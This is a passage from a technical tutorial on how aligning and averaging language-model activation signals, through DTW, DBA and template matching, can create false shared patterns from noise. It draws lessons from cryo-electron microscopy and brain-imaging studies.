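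The result still depends on the starting template, and the mean can be a bad place to start. Suppose the signals are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and values shifted off one end wrap around to the other. Shifting either signal by one step makes it identical to the other, but their mean is (0, 0), which is equally far from every shift of both signals. If the software leaves tied signals where they are, the loop stops immediately with a flat template. Starting from either signal instead gives a perfect fit. Devilliers and colleagues show that, as with DBA, the final template is a local optimum if there are no such ties, but noise can bias even the best possible template, including the elastic mean, however large the group is.

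If the warps can vary continuously, the template may keep changing by tiny amounts, so the analyst has to set a threshold for stopping, such as when a round lowers the error by less than 0.1%. Both steps of the loop must also reduce the same error. If the analyst fits the warps using the error on the responses' own clocks but then takes an unweighted average on the template's clock, the total error can rise from one round to the next. Williams and colleagues avoid this by choosing the template that minimises the error on the responses' own clocks. As in DBA, this gives a response more weight at template positions where it spends longer.

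Williams and colleagues found that the search for the best linear or piecewise-linear warp has many local optima, so they try random changes, large at first and then gradually smaller, and keep only those that lower the error. The error still never rises, but different runs can end at different templates. The analyst should centre the warps in each run before comparing templates, because otherwise two templates with the same events in the same order can look different only because the events come earlier in one.

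## How alignment produces shared patterns from noise

Aligning responses to a template can produce a clear peak in their average even when the responses have nothing in common. Suppose each response gives a trace of 100 values, all independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the template has a single peak at position 50. The analyst shifts each trace so that its highest value lands at position 50, moves any values that fall off one end to the other, and averages the traces.

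The highest of 100 such values is 2.51 on average, so the aligned average has a peak of about 2.51. The values of a whole trace add up to 0 on average, so the other 99 positions must add up to −2.51, or −0.025 each. The table shows these averages with their standard deviations:

| Traces | Peak | Each other position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.51 ± 0.43 | −0.025 ± 0.97 |
| 50 | 2.51 ± 0.06 | −0.025 ± 0.14 |
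| 5,000 | 2.51 ± 0.006 | −0.025 ± 0.014 |

With alignment, adding more traces makes the false peak steadier but does not shrink it. Without alignment, the highest point in the average of 50 traces would be only about 0.35 and would keep shrinking as the analyst added traces.

An ordinary significance test doesn't show that the peak is false. With 50 traces, a t-test at position 50 would put the peak about 41 standard errors above zero, because the test assumes that the values weren't chosen for their height. Longer traces produce a higher false peak because there are more values to choose from. With 1,000 positions, it rises to 3.24.

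### Einstein from noise and the HIV dispute

Structural biologists call this effect "Einstein from noise". If a researcher uses a portrait of Einstein as the template, shifts each image of pure noise to the position where it best matches the portrait, and averages the shifted images, the average looks like Einstein. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026), in *Einstein from Noise*, credit a 2009 paper with popularizing the name, but researchers had noticed the effect by 1998.

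The effect is a practical danger in cryo-electron microscopy, which reconstructs the three-dimensional structure of a molecule from images of many frozen copies. A strong electron beam would damage the molecules, so researchers use a weak one and get very noisy images, which they have to align and average.

In 2013, Mao and colleagues published the structure of a protein complex from the surface of HIV. Henderson, van Heel and Subramaniam criticized it in the same journal. The main question was whether the images contained the molecule or only noise. Henderson explained how a template can produce a convincing structure from noise, and van Heel demonstrated this with random images. Mao and colleagues defended their structure in a reply.

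A template can affect such a result during selection as well as alignment. Before alignment, microscopists often search each large image for spots that resemble the molecule and cut them out. In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2026) ran this search on 1,000 images of pure noise, using views of a known molecule as templates, and collected 200,000 matches. Standard software then sorted the matches into groups and averaged each group without rotating the images. The averages closely resembled the views used in the search, so selection alone had produced the structure.

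Analysts of model responses could make the same mistake by keeping only the responses that fit a template well. The overlap of two signals is the sum, over all positions, of the product of their values, and the template is scaled so that its overlap with itself is 1. If an analyst keeps the 5 of 50 noise traces that fit the template best, the average of those 5 has an expected overlap of 1.7 with the template, even without any shifting. The expected overlap would be 0 if the analyst picked 5 traces at random.

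### Which features of the template reappear

A Fourier transform splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. The phases largely determine where the signal has peaks and edges.

Balanov and colleagues proved that, for independent Gaussian noise and shifts that wrap around, the phases of the aligned average converge to those of the template as the number of traces, M, grows. The mean squared phase error falls in proportion to 1/M. In the example with a single peak, the typical phase error is about 22 degrees with 50 traces and 2 degrees with 5,000. The magnitudes converge to positive values but not necessarily to the template's proportions. The false pattern therefore has its features in the same places as the template, though their relative sizes may differ.

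Under stronger conditions, the magnitudes match too. The average converges to the template multiplied by σ√(2 log d), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and d is the signal's length, if the signal is very long, if shifted copies of the template barely overlap, and if no single wave dominates. A single peak meets these conditions. At d = 100, the formula gives 3.03 instead of the true 2.51, because it is accurate only for much longer signals.

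In this case, the squared phase error of a wave with magnitude |X| in the template is about

1 / (4 M |X|² log d)

so the strongest waves settle first. For a template with one broad hump, these are the slow waves, and the overall rise and fall would appear before any fine detail. Balanov and colleagues recommend smooth templates for cryo-electron microscopy, since templates with strong high frequencies are easier to reproduce from noise.

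Some bias remains even if the noise isn't Gaussian or independent. Let a and b be the overlaps of one noise trace with the template at two different shifts. The larger of the two is

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

If the noise has mean 0 at every position, the overlaps a and b both average 0, so the larger one averages half the mean of |a − b|, which is positive unless a and b are always equal. Adding more shifts can't lower the maximum, so the aligned average has a positive expected overlap with the template. For the single peak and independent Gaussian noise, the expected overlap is 0.56 with two possible shifts, 0.85 with three and 2.51 with a hundred.

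### Rotations and sign flips

The same argument applies to other kinds of alignment, such as rotation, which Yin and Ling (2026) studied in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*. Their template A is a cloud of points, and each observation Δ is a cloud of the same number of points that contains only Gaussian noise. For each observation, they find the rotation or reflection R̂ that makes the template overlap most with the noise. They then apply the inverse of R̂ to the observation and average the results.

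Rotating the noise back gives the same overlap as rotating the template forward, so

⟨E[R̂ᵀΔ], A⟩ = E[ max over R of ⟨Δ, RA⟩ ] > 0

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the overlap and E is the average over the noise. Any rotation fixed in advance would give an average overlap of 0. The overlap is positive because the noise itself determines which rotation fits best.

In one dimension, alignment can only keep or flip each trace's sign. For a template of length 1, flipping every noise trace that overlaps negatively with it makes the traces average 0.80 times the template. Because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, an analyst could easily create this bias by computing one component per response and flipping each to match a template.

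A singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into separate patterns, each with its own strength. Yin and Ling also found that the average of the aligned noise has the same patterns as the template but different strengths. If all the patterns in the template are equally strong, the average is an exact multiple of the template.

One demonstration used a template of 4,000 points in the shape of Mickey Mouse's head. Averaging about 10,000 clouds of noise aligned to the template made the head visible, even when each cloud lacked one of the three dimensions. The number of clouds needed to reach a given similarity to the template grew roughly in proportion to the number of points.

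More dimensions allow more rotations, which increases the bias. Suppose an analyst reduces activations to 40 components and rotates each response to match a template of 300 tokens with 40 equally strong patterns. Yin and Ling's lower bound implies a false pattern with a typical size of at least 0.26 noise standard deviations per value. Averaging 50 responses leaves random noise of only 0.14 standard deviations. Responses from one model share the same axes and need no rotation, but an analyst might rotate activations to compare different models.

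### When a weak event is really there

A real event may barely change the false pattern. Yin and Ling added a signal of strength η to the noise and found that, for small η, the average changes only in proportion to η², provided the template has at least as many patterns as the observations have dimensions. A signal with a tenth of the strength has about a hundredth of the effect. Effects proportional to η cancel out because reversing the sign of an observation also reverses the sign of the best-fitting rotation, which leaves the aligned result unchanged. In their simulations, the exponent was between 1.74 and 1.87 rather than 2, a difference they attribute to simulation error and the use of finite signal strengths.

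Shifts behave in much the same way. In the opening example, suppose every trace also contains a real event that lasts for one token and comes at a random position:

| Height of the real event | Traces aligned on it | Peak of the aligned average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 2.51 |
| 1 | 8% | 2.54 |
| 2 | 32% | 2.73 |
| 3 | 68% | 3.23 |
| 5 | 99% | 5.00 |

An event as high as the noise's standard deviation adds only 0.03 to the peak, because in 92% of traces some other value is higher. Pure noise gives a peak of almost 2.54, so a peak of that height can look like strong evidence of a shared event when there is none. The analyst can judge the peak's height only by running the same procedure on data without the event, as a later section describes.

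### Whether repeated alignment removes the bias

Using the aligned average as the next template doesn't help in the opening example. With many traces, the first average is almost exactly the original peak with a different height and a slightly lower baseline. Neither difference changes which shift fits best, so the next round aligns every trace as before and returns the same average.

Expectation-maximisation takes a more cautious approach. It gives every possible shift a weight based on how well it fits, averages over all of them, and repeats the process with the new average. Soft-DTW similarly averages over many alignments. Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026), in *Expectation-Maximization for Low-SNR Multi-Reference Alignment*, studied what happens when the data contain only noise. With unlimited data, the phases of the starting template never change, however many rounds the analyst runs.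 The magnitudes do shrink, but slowly. For noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a small starting magnitude |X₀|, the fraction left after T rounds is about

1 / √(1 + 2T|X₀|²)

If |X₀| is 0.1, 71% of the magnitude remains after 50 rounds and 22% after 1,000. For very long signals, the template hardly changes over any fixed number of rounds.

With n traces, the phases drift away from the starting template, and after T rounds their squared error is at most roughly proportional to T²/n. Four times as many traces therefore allow about twice as many rounds before the drift reaches the same size, so the starting template's influence lasts longer with more data.

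When the data contain a weak signal, the number of rounds needed to move away from a small starting template grows at least in proportion to 1/SNR, where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the signal's average squared value divided by the variance of the noise. Progress is even slower close to the true signal, where the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/SNR².

Balanov and colleagues illustrated this with 20,000 noisy, shifted images of Newton, with an image of Einstein as the starting template. At an SNR of 0.005, the estimate moved towards Newton for about 50 rounds and then became steadily noisier. The likelihood, which measures how well the estimate fits the data, never falls during expectation-maximisation, and in this experiment it rose sharply just as the estimate began to get worse.

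They also tested the version that uses only the best shift for each image, which is closer to DBA and to repeated re-alignment. This version showed no such reversal. At very low SNR it reproduced Einstein, and as the SNR rose it switched abruptly to recovering Newton.

### Why more data do not correct the template

Alternating alignment and averaging can also distort a real pattern, as Devilliers and colleagues proved for transformations that preserve a signal's size, such as shifts and rotations. They considered the best possible template, the one that minimises the average squared distance to the aligned signals, with unlimited data. Its distance from the true pattern t, which they call the consistency bias, lies between

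σK − 2‖t‖ and σK + 2‖t‖

Here ‖t‖ is the size of the pattern (the square root of its sum of squares), and σ is the size of the noise over the whole signal. K is the highest average overlap that alignment can produce between a template of size 1 and noise of size 1. When the noise is strong, the bias therefore grows in proportion to σ.

In the opening example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at each of 100 positions, so σ = √100 = 10. The false peak of 2.51 means that K is at least 0.25. If ‖t‖ is below σK/3, the bias is larger than ‖t‖, so the best-fitting template is further from the true pattern than a flat line at zero is. This would happen with a real one-token event less than 0.84 high.

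In the previous section's simulation, Devilliers and colleagues used 100,000 shifted signals, with noise that had a standard deviation of 1.25 at each of the 64 points. The final template was 0.11σ from the true one. To check whether a larger sample would help, they compared the average squared distance from each template to the aligned signals. This distance was lower for the final template than for the true one, and stayed lower as they added signals. The error therefore came from the objective, not the sample size.

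*Inconsistency of Template Estimation by Minimizing of the Variance/Pre-Variance* (Devilliers, Allassonnière and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to some transformations that change a signal's size. The bias still appears once the noise is strong enough, and adding a penalty on the transformations doesn't always remove it. The penalties on time warps in the previous section may therefore reduce the bias without eliminating it.

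### The same effect in DTW

These theorems cover reversible alignments, such as shifts and rotations, so they don't apply to DTW's many-to-one matches. But DTW also picks the alignment that makes a response look most like the template, and in a small example it produces the same kind of bias.

Take the template (−1, 1) and responses of three tokens, each −1 or 1 with equal probability. DTW has to match the first token to position 1 and the last to position 2. It matches the middle token to whichever position has the same value. (If two paths are equally good, assume that DTW prefers diagonal steps.)

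There are eight equally likely responses. Across them, position 1 receives eight first tokens, which add up to 0, and four middle tokens of −1. Its new value is therefore −4/12 = −1/3. By the same calculation, position 2 gets 1/3. Starting from the opposite template reverses the signs:

| Starting template | After one round of DBA | After further rounds | F per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
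| (−1, 1) | (−1/3, 1/3) | No change | 2.67 |
| (1, −1) | (1/3, −1/3) | No change | 2.67 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No change | 3 |

The same noise gives a rising or a falling template, depending on where DBA starts. Using more responses from the same distribution doesn't change these values. The flat template correctly describes this noise but has the highest F, so an analyst who compares several starts and keeps the template with the lowest F would choose a false pattern.

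Restricting the alignment reduces the bias. In the opening example, limiting shifts to 5 positions in either direction leaves 11 values to choose from and lowers the false peak from 2.51 to 1.59. Limiting shifts to 1 position lowers it to 0.85. A narrow DTW band should help for the same reason.

The result of Devilliers and colleagues extends to the elastic mean because a warp leaves the total size of the transformed slopes q unchanged. However, their model adds noise directly to the function being aligned, which here is q. Noise in an activation signal changes q in a more complicated way, so the size of the bias may differ.

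Alignment also affects any later analysis. Chabassier and colleagues criticise an earlier method because it aligns curves to a common mean and then analyses them without accounting for the bias and dependence that alignment introduces. The t-test in the opening example has the same flaw.

Earlier sections recommended looking for the peak in signals that the analyst didn't use for the alignment. This works if their noise is independent of the noise in the aligned signal, but signals read from the same activations may share noise. If two Gaussian noise signals have a correlation of 0.4 at each token, aligning on the first also produces a peak of 0.4 × 2.51 = 1.0 in the second. The analyst should check how strongly the two signals are correlated away from the event before treating a peak in the second as confirmation.

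### Noise that lasts for several tokens

Noise in an activation signal is probably correlated between nearby tokens, since they share most of their context. Balanov and colleagues' phase result still holds for correlated Gaussian noise if the correlation between two positions depends only on their distance around a circle, where the last position is next to the first. Responses don't meet this condition because their ends don't connect to their beginnings.

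They also simulated correlations that depend on distance along a line, which is a better model of text. For short signals, the phase error eventually stopped falling as they added traces. For signals of 1,024 positions, it again fell in proportion to 1/M. The phases of a long response could therefore still converge to those of the template. However, real activation noise may also change in character between the start and end of a response, which they didn't simulate.

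Correlation between neighboring positions makes the false event lower but wider. Suppose the 100 positions are divided into 10 blocks of 10, and every value in a block is the same random number. The analyst shifts each trace so its highest block lands on the template's event. The highest of 10 random numbers averages 1.54, so the aligned average has a plateau of that height lasting 10 tokens. A reader might find this more convincing than a one-token spike, because many real events, such as a sentence of refusal, also last several tokens.

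Smoothing the signals before alignment can make real events easier to find and shrink false peaks. Suppose the noise is independent from token to token, and each trace contains a real event of height 1 that fills one window of 10 tokens. Without smoothing, the highest token falls inside the event in only about half of the traces. Averaging the tokens in each window cuts the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.32 but leaves the event at full height. The highest window is then the right one in about 92% of traces. In traces without an event, the false peak falls from 2.51 to 0.49.

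Smoothing helps only when the noise varies faster than the event. In the example with blocks, all the tokens in a block have the same noise, so averaging them reduces neither the noise nor the false plateau. To find out how much smoothing would help, the analyst can measure how quickly the correlation between tokens falls with distance in stretches of the responses where no event occurs.

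## Which responses the template represents and which it leaves out

A template can misrepresent a group of responses even when the signals contain no noise, because it can represent some events but not others. The responses A = (0, 1, 0), B = (0, 2, 0) and C = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) from the section on medoids show this. B's event is higher than A's, and C has a second event.

### Omitted and duplicated events

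With A as the template, C's second event has no position of its own. If DTW matches C's first event to A's event, it has to match the rest of C, the values 0, 1 and 0, to A's final zero. Those three values average 0.33, and averaging over all three responses reduces the second event from 1 to 0.11.

With C as the template, the opposite can happen. A's single event can be matched to C's first event, its second, or both, all at a total cost of 1. For B, matching either the first or the second event costs 2, while matching both costs 6. The table shows how much the aligned average depends on which of the tied paths is chosen.

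| Template | A's event goes to | B's event goes to | Aligned average | Responses that reach 1 at the second event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | – | (0, 1.33, 0.11) | No such position |
| C | First | First | (0, 1.33, 0, 0.33, 0) | 1 of 3 |
| C | Both | First | (0, 1.33, 0.33, 0.67, 0) | 2 of 3 |
| C | First | Second | (0, 0.67, 0, 1, 0) | 2 of 3 |

Only C has two events, but in the last two rows most of the group seems to have the second one. The three rows with C as the template have the same total cost, so the cost can't be used to choose between them. In real signals, small random differences would align some single-event responses with the first peak and some with the second. The average would then show two events, each apparently present in about half of the group.

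To find omitted events, the analyst can check which tokens contribute most to the total distance of each alignment. When DTW aligns C to A, the entire distance comes from C's fourth token. If the tokens that contribute most in many responses come from similar text, such as a safety warning, the template probably lacks a position for that text. Duplicated events are easier to find by counting the events in each response before alignment.

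### Comparing two groups on one template

These errors matter most when an analyst compares two kinds of response. Suppose a group contains 40 refusals and 10 compliant answers, all the same length and already aligned, and the template is their mean. The template then lies a fifth of the way from the average refusal to the average compliant answer. If D is the squared distance between those two averages, the template's squared distance is 0.04D from the average refusal and 0.64D from the average compliant answer.

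If the responses in each group have an average squared distance of D from their own group's average, their average squared distance from the template is 1.04D for refusals and 1.64D for compliant answers. An analyst could therefore report that the model is 58% more variable when it complies, although the two groups are equally variable. Compliant answers would probably also need larger time warps to fit the template, which could look like irregular pacing.

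Differences in length add another distortion. If the template has 100 positions, a typical refusal of 100 tokens supplies about one token per position, while a compliant answer of 400 tokens supplies about four. Averaging four tokens halves the standard deviation of independent noise and cuts a one-token event to a quarter of its height. Compliant answers would therefore seem to have smoother signals and weaker events.

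### The precedent in brain imaging

Unequal processing of this kind could produce a false medical result, as brain-imaging researchers found in *Bias in estimation of hippocampal atrophy using deformation-based morphometry* (Yushkevich, Avants and colleagues, 2010). The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. To measure the loss, researchers outline the hippocampus in a first scan, warp that scan to match a later one, and calculate how much the warp shrinks the outlined region.

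The usual procedure rotated and shifted the later scan to line it up with the first before computing the warp. This required interpolating between the later scan's original points, which blurred it slightly, while the first scan stayed sharp. Similarly, shifting a response by half a token with linear interpolation lowers a one-token event from a height of 1 to 0.5, while the event keeps its full height in an unshifted response.

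Yushkevich and colleagues looked for bias in scans of 80 people with mild cognitive impairment, a condition that can precede Alzheimer's disease, and 57 healthy controls. They fit a line through the losses measured at 6 and 12 months and extended it back to time zero, when there had been no time for any loss. Measured losses of 2% and 3%, for example, would imply a loss of 1% at time zero. They also compared two scans of the same person from the same day.

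Both checks showed an overestimate of the same order of magnitude as the real yearly loss in people with mild cognitive impairment. Composing the transformations meant that the software interpolated the later scan only once, but some asymmetry remained because the first scan started without any interpolation. Splitting the rotation and shift T into two equal halves, T = T^½ ∘ T^½, and moving each scan halfway towards the other removed the bias. In the one-token example, moving each response by a quarter of a token lowers both events to 0.75, so no false difference appears.

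Reuter, Schmansky and colleagues argued in *Within-subject template estimation for unbiased longitudinal image analysis* (2012) that equal interpolation is not enough to prevent bias, because using the first scan to set up later steps, for instance by copying its labels to the other scans, can also create it. Their method aligns all scans of a person to a median image, recomputes the median, and repeats. It ignores the order of the scans and processes each one the same way. The median image is a common starting point for later measurements, but each scan can then depart from it.

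The two papers differ on how much the bias matters for comparing groups. Yushkevich and colleagues found that it had little effect on the sample size a clinical trial would need if researchers compared patients with controls instead of using the patients' loss alone, as one would expect if the bias inflates the measured loss in both groups by similar amounts. Reuter and colleagues consider equal bias unlikely in general, because one group usually changes little while the other degenerates. Their concern seems more relevant to refusals and compliant answers, since a template built mainly from refusals favours refusals.

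When a template could bias a comparison, the safest choice is sometimes to drop it. *Longitudinal Assessment of Global and Regional Rate of Grey Matter Atrophy*, a study of 1,172 older adults, used a template whose left and right halves differed. The results suggested a difference between the two sides of the brain, but the template could have biased a comparison between them, so the study pooled both sides.

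An analyst could also measure each response before aligning it. *Methodological considerations in longitudinal morphometry of traumatic brain injury* points out that raters can avoid bias fairly easily when they outline a brain region separately in each scan, because they can work without knowing which scan came first. Similarly, the analyst could record the height of the refusal peak in each unaligned response and then compare the groups. But separate measurements tend to be noisier than a direct comparison.

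### Giving subgroups equal weight

If the analyst needs a common template, weights can stop the larger subgroup from dominating it. The objective becomes

F(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ · DTW(z, xᵢ)²

with wᵢ = 1/40 for each refusal and 1/10 for each compliant answer. The DBA update is then a weighted mean, and the proof that F can't rise still holds. In the example with squared distance D, the template moves to the midpoint, at D/4 from both averages. The smaller subgroup now supplies half of the template, so the template's noise has a standard deviation 25% higher than without weights.

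The weights need to account for the length of responses as well as their number, because DBA counts every matched token. At a typical position of a 100-position template, ten compliant answers of 400 tokens supply about as many values as forty refusals of 100 tokens. The analyst should check what share of the matched values comes from each subgroup and, if necessary, divide each response's weight by its length.

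Building the template in two steps avoids most of this bookkeeping. *Longitudinal deformation based morphometry pipeline to study neuroanatomical differences in structural MRI* describes software that builds one template per person from all of that person's scans, then a second template from the personal ones. The same approach would work for responses if the analyst built one template for refusals and another of the same length for compliant answers, then aligned and averaged the two.

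Equal weights work for comparing subgroups but are wrong for describing what the model usually does. If a model refuses 80% of the time, weighting refusals and compliant responses equally puts the template halfway between them, which is not typical of the model.

### Mixtures of routes

Weights can't help when the subgroups do different things. Suppose 40 responses follow the route (0, 1, 0), with a rise in the signal, and 10 follow the route (0, −1, 0), with a dip. Averaging by position gives (0, 0.6, 0), which hides the dip completely. DTW does something stranger. The template with the lowest F is

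(0, 0.8, 0, −0.2, 0)

or the same events in reverse order. To see why, consider the position that receives the rise from 40 responses. DTW can match a zero from each of the other 10 to it, so the mean is 40/50 = 0.8. By the same reasoning, the dip becomes −10/50 = −0.2. F is 16 for this template, compared with 32 if the rises and dips share a position.

The template shows a strong rise followed by a slight dip, but no response has both. A reader who took the template as the typical response would therefore be wrong. The order of the two events is also arbitrary, because the reversed template has the same F. With equal weights, the events would have heights of 0.5 and −0.5, but the template would still combine two routes that never occur in the same response.

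The median doesn't solve this problem. At the position of the rise, 40 values are 1 and 10 are 0, so the median is 1. At the position of the dip, the median is 0. The median template reproduces the larger subgroup exactly and omits the smaller one. Ignoring the minority is useful when combining several scans of one person, because a value far from the others is usually an error, but a response that takes a different route through a problem is not an error.

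Research on DNA data storage has measured how mixing affects reconstruction. The technology writes data as DNA strands and reads several error-prone copies of each. Software groups the copies by strand, sometimes wrongly, and then reconstructs each strand from its group. *Trace Reconstruction with Language Models* (Weindel, Girsch and Heckel, 2026) replaced between 2% and 20% of the copies with copies of other strands, and every method it tested became less accurate. Training the paper's own model on mixed groups made it more robust.

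That kind of robustness would be harmful here. Each DNA group has one correct strand, so ignoring sequences that don't belong to it improves the answer. The 10 responses with a dip do belong to their group, so an algorithm that learned to ignore them would produce a cleaner template that describes the group less accurately.

A histogram of the matched values at each template position shows the mixture. In the example, the histogram at the rise has one cluster at 1, another at 0, and nothing near the template's value of 0.8. The analyst can then check whether the responses with the rise also have the dip.

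### Steps in a different order

Two responses can contain the same steps but not fit on one time axis because the steps come in different orders, as in the earlier example where refusal and hedging appeared in opposite orders.

Suppose the five steps of one response correspond, in order, to steps 3, 1, 2, 5 and 4 of another. An order-preserving path can match at most three of them correctly, for example those that correspond to steps 1, 2 and 5, because no increasing series in the list is longer. It has to pair the others with the wrong steps. If the order is fully reversed, the path can match only one step correctly.

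*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models' written reasoning keeps its order across languages. The study gave six models the same questions in seven languages, using three sets of academic, common-sense and science problems. For pairs of responses that both reached the correct answer, it used sentence embeddings to compare every step in one response with every step in the other. One score measures how well the steps match in content, and another measures whether the matches come in the same order.

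The order score gives each pair of steps in one response 1 point if their matches appear in the same order in the other response and −1 if the order is reversed, then averages the points over all pairs. If three steps match positions 1, 3 and 2, two pairs keep their order and one is reversed, so the score is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The score ranges from −1 for a full reversal to 1 for a perfect order.

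Across the 18 combinations of model and problem set, the average order score was between 0.31 and 0.47. These low scores overstate the amount of reordering because of how the score handles uncertain matches. It cubes the similarities and spreads each step's weight across the possible matches in proportion to the results, rather than choosing one match per step. Suppose two responses have three matching steps in the same order, and each step has a similarity of 0.8 to its true match and 0.4 to the other two steps. The weights are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the order score is only 0.68.

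Human readers noticed the differences. Bilingual annotators rated how equivalent the reasoning was in 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs, without seeing the scores. Their ratings correlated with the order score (0.42 for English–Chinese and 0.38 for English–Spanish) but had essentially no correlation with the overall similarity of the two responses. When asked what differed, they mentioned step order, missing content and level of detail.

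Responses to one prompt probably vary less than responses across languages. Sun and colleagues also compared responses to an English question with responses to an English paraphrase of it. The steps matched better than across languages for 272 of 337 questions, and the order score was higher for both models and all three problem sets. They did not sample several responses to an identical prompt, so how much the order varies among such responses is unknown. They also studied only text, and activations might keep more or less of the order than text does.

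DTW requires the last tokens of two responses to be matched to each other, but responses that reach the same conclusion may not end similarly. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the final step matched less well than the middle steps, even though every pair gave the same correct answer.

When responses contain the same steps in different orders, the analyst can match the steps by content and report their order separately, as Sun and colleagues do, or use optimal transport, which can match tokens out of order. Neither method places every response's steps on a single time axis in their original order.

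### One template per cluster

If a group contains several routes, each route can have its own template. K-means clustering with DTW starts with K templates, then repeatedly assigns each response to the nearest template and recomputes each template from the responses assigned to it. With K = 2, the 40 rises and 10 dips in the previous example form separate clusters, and the total F drops from 16 to 0.

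However, a drop in F is weak evidence for two routes. The lowest possible F never rises as K grows, and it reaches 0 when every response is its own template. Clustering can also divide noise into convincing types. DBA produced either a rising or a falling template from the random values of −1 and 1, depending on its start, and k-means could easily produce both from the same values, as two routes.

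Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, used this kind of clustering, with soft-DTW and k-means, to study how language models' uncertainty changed as they trained on maths problems without being given the correct answers. Each curve follows one token in the responses to one prompt and records the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, every five training steps. The horizontal axis is therefore training time, and the units are tokens, not responses.

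They set K = 3 in advance because they expected a middle state between routine calculation and open-ended thinking. In every model they found a low, a medium and a high cluster. Digits and operators were common in the low cluster, words such as "Let" and "So" in the medium one, and words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in the high one.

The three levels alone are weak evidence of three states. The cluster templates were mostly flat, and for flat curves DTW mainly compares height. If the heights were spread evenly between 0 and 3, k-means with K = 3 would still divide them into low, medium and high bands, centred near 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The words in each cluster are better evidence because the clustering used only entropy. But Zhang and colleagues listed words only from the half of each cluster closest to its centre, which makes the clusters look more distinct than they are.

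Clustering also makes the templates noisier and harder to compare. Dividing 32 responses into four equal clusters leaves eight in each, which doubles the standard deviation of the noise in each template. Each template also has its own time axis, so position 40 on one need not correspond to position 40 on another. To compare the timing of two routes, the analyst has to align their templates, and events found in only one route will again lack a counterpart.

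### Comparing each response with many references

An analyst who doesn't want to choose one template can align each response with many references. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* scores a machine text by averaging its DTW distances to 50 human texts. The distances are calculated from two signals, diversity, which falls when a text repeats word sequences, and coherence, which measures how predictable the text is to another language model. The paper compares these scores with human quality ratings of 250 machine texts.

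The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with closeness to the human diversity curves, but only 0.15 with closeness to the human coherence curves. A simpler score, which compared each text's average coherence and diversity with those of one human text on the same prompt, reached 0.53 without any alignment. The study concludes that its results don't establish an advantage for DTW over simpler measures. The 50 references came from 50 different prompts, so the DTW score measures resemblance to human writing in general, not to good answers to the same prompt.

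Averaging a response's distance over many references doesn't remove the influence of the larger subgroup. Suppose the references are the 40 rises and 10 dips from the earlier example, where the squared DTW distance between a rise and a dip is 2. A new response with a rise has an average squared distance of 10 × 2/50 = 0.4, and one with a dip has 40 × 2/50 = 1.6. The response with a dip looks four times as unusual, even though it matches ten references exactly.

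Using the distance to the nearest reference gives both responses a score of 0. This measure is better for checking whether a response follows any familiar route. But the nearest distance tends to shrink as references are added, so responses on a route with 40 references tend to score lower than responses on a route with 10. The analyst can correct for this by drawing the same number of references from each route.

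### Templates with branches

A graph can keep several routes in one template. Its nodes are template positions, and arrows show which position can follow which. A response can take any route from the start to the end, and DTW needs only a small change to find the cheapest one:

D(v, j) = c(v, j) + min{ D(v, j−1), D(u, j), D(u, j−1) }

Here v is a node and j is a token of the response. The minimum covers every node u with an arrow to v, whereas ordinary DTW uses only the previous position.

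For A, B and C, the analyst can take the five positions of C and add an arrow from the first event directly to the final zero. A and B follow this arrow, with alignment penalties of 0 and 1, and C passes through all five positions with a penalty of 0. Only one response passes through the second event, which is the correct count. The rises and dips likewise become two branches, one with 40 responses and the other with 10.

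Biologists build such graphs from DNA and protein sequences with partial order alignment. The method adds one sequence at a time, merges the parts that match the existing graph, and creates new branches for the rest. Two DNA letters are either the same or different, but activations almost never match exactly, so the analyst would need a threshold for merging two values. A strict threshold gives nearly every response its own branch, while a loose one merges different routes. The graph can also depend on the order in which the analyst adds the responses.

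In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues built branching templates from the written reasoning of four large models. They had another language model divide each response into short lines of thought, each leading to an answer. Each distinct answer became a node in a graph, and arrows showed whether the model had confirmed an answer, corrected it or gone back to an earlier one. They then grouped responses to similar questions by difficulty and number of distinct answers, and overlaid their graphs.

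In the combined graphs, the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, tended to branch out, and the correct answer could appear at almost any stage. The other three models followed a more direct path, usually reached the correct answer last, and then checked it repeatedly. A single average sequence would have hidden this difference in branching.

Their graphs still depend on choices that can hide routes. They align nodes mostly by the order in which new answers appear, so the third answer in one response is matched with the third answer in another, regardless of what the answers are. They also remove nodes and arrows whose frequency is below a threshold, such as 0.3, which would delete the route with the dip because only a fifth of the responses take it. Because they generated one response per question, the patterns describe how a model handles similar questions, not how its responses to one prompt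 vary.

Reordered steps are also hard to represent with branches. In a graph without loops, a response that checks before calculating and one that calculates before checking need separate branches, each with its own copy of both steps. Four steps that can come in any order would need up to 24 routes, and in a group of 32 responses, most of those routes would have only one or two responses.

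## Testing whether a shared pattern depends on the template

A peak in an aligned average looks the same whether it comes from the responses, the template or the fitting. The analyst can look for its source by changing one part of the procedure at a time and checking whether the peak remains.

### Swapping the template

In *Temporal alignment of electrocorticographic recordings for upper limb movement*, a study of brain activity during arm movements, DTW aligned every trial to one reference trial, and each trial took a turn as the reference. For a group of responses, a similar test would be:

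1. Choose ten starting responses, such as the medoid and nine random members of the group.
2. From each start, build DBA templates of three lengths, for example by resampling the start to half, equal and double its length.
3. Align all the responses to each of the 30 templates, and record which token of each response lands on the peak.
4. Count the templates for which most responses have the same token, within about five tokens, under the peak.

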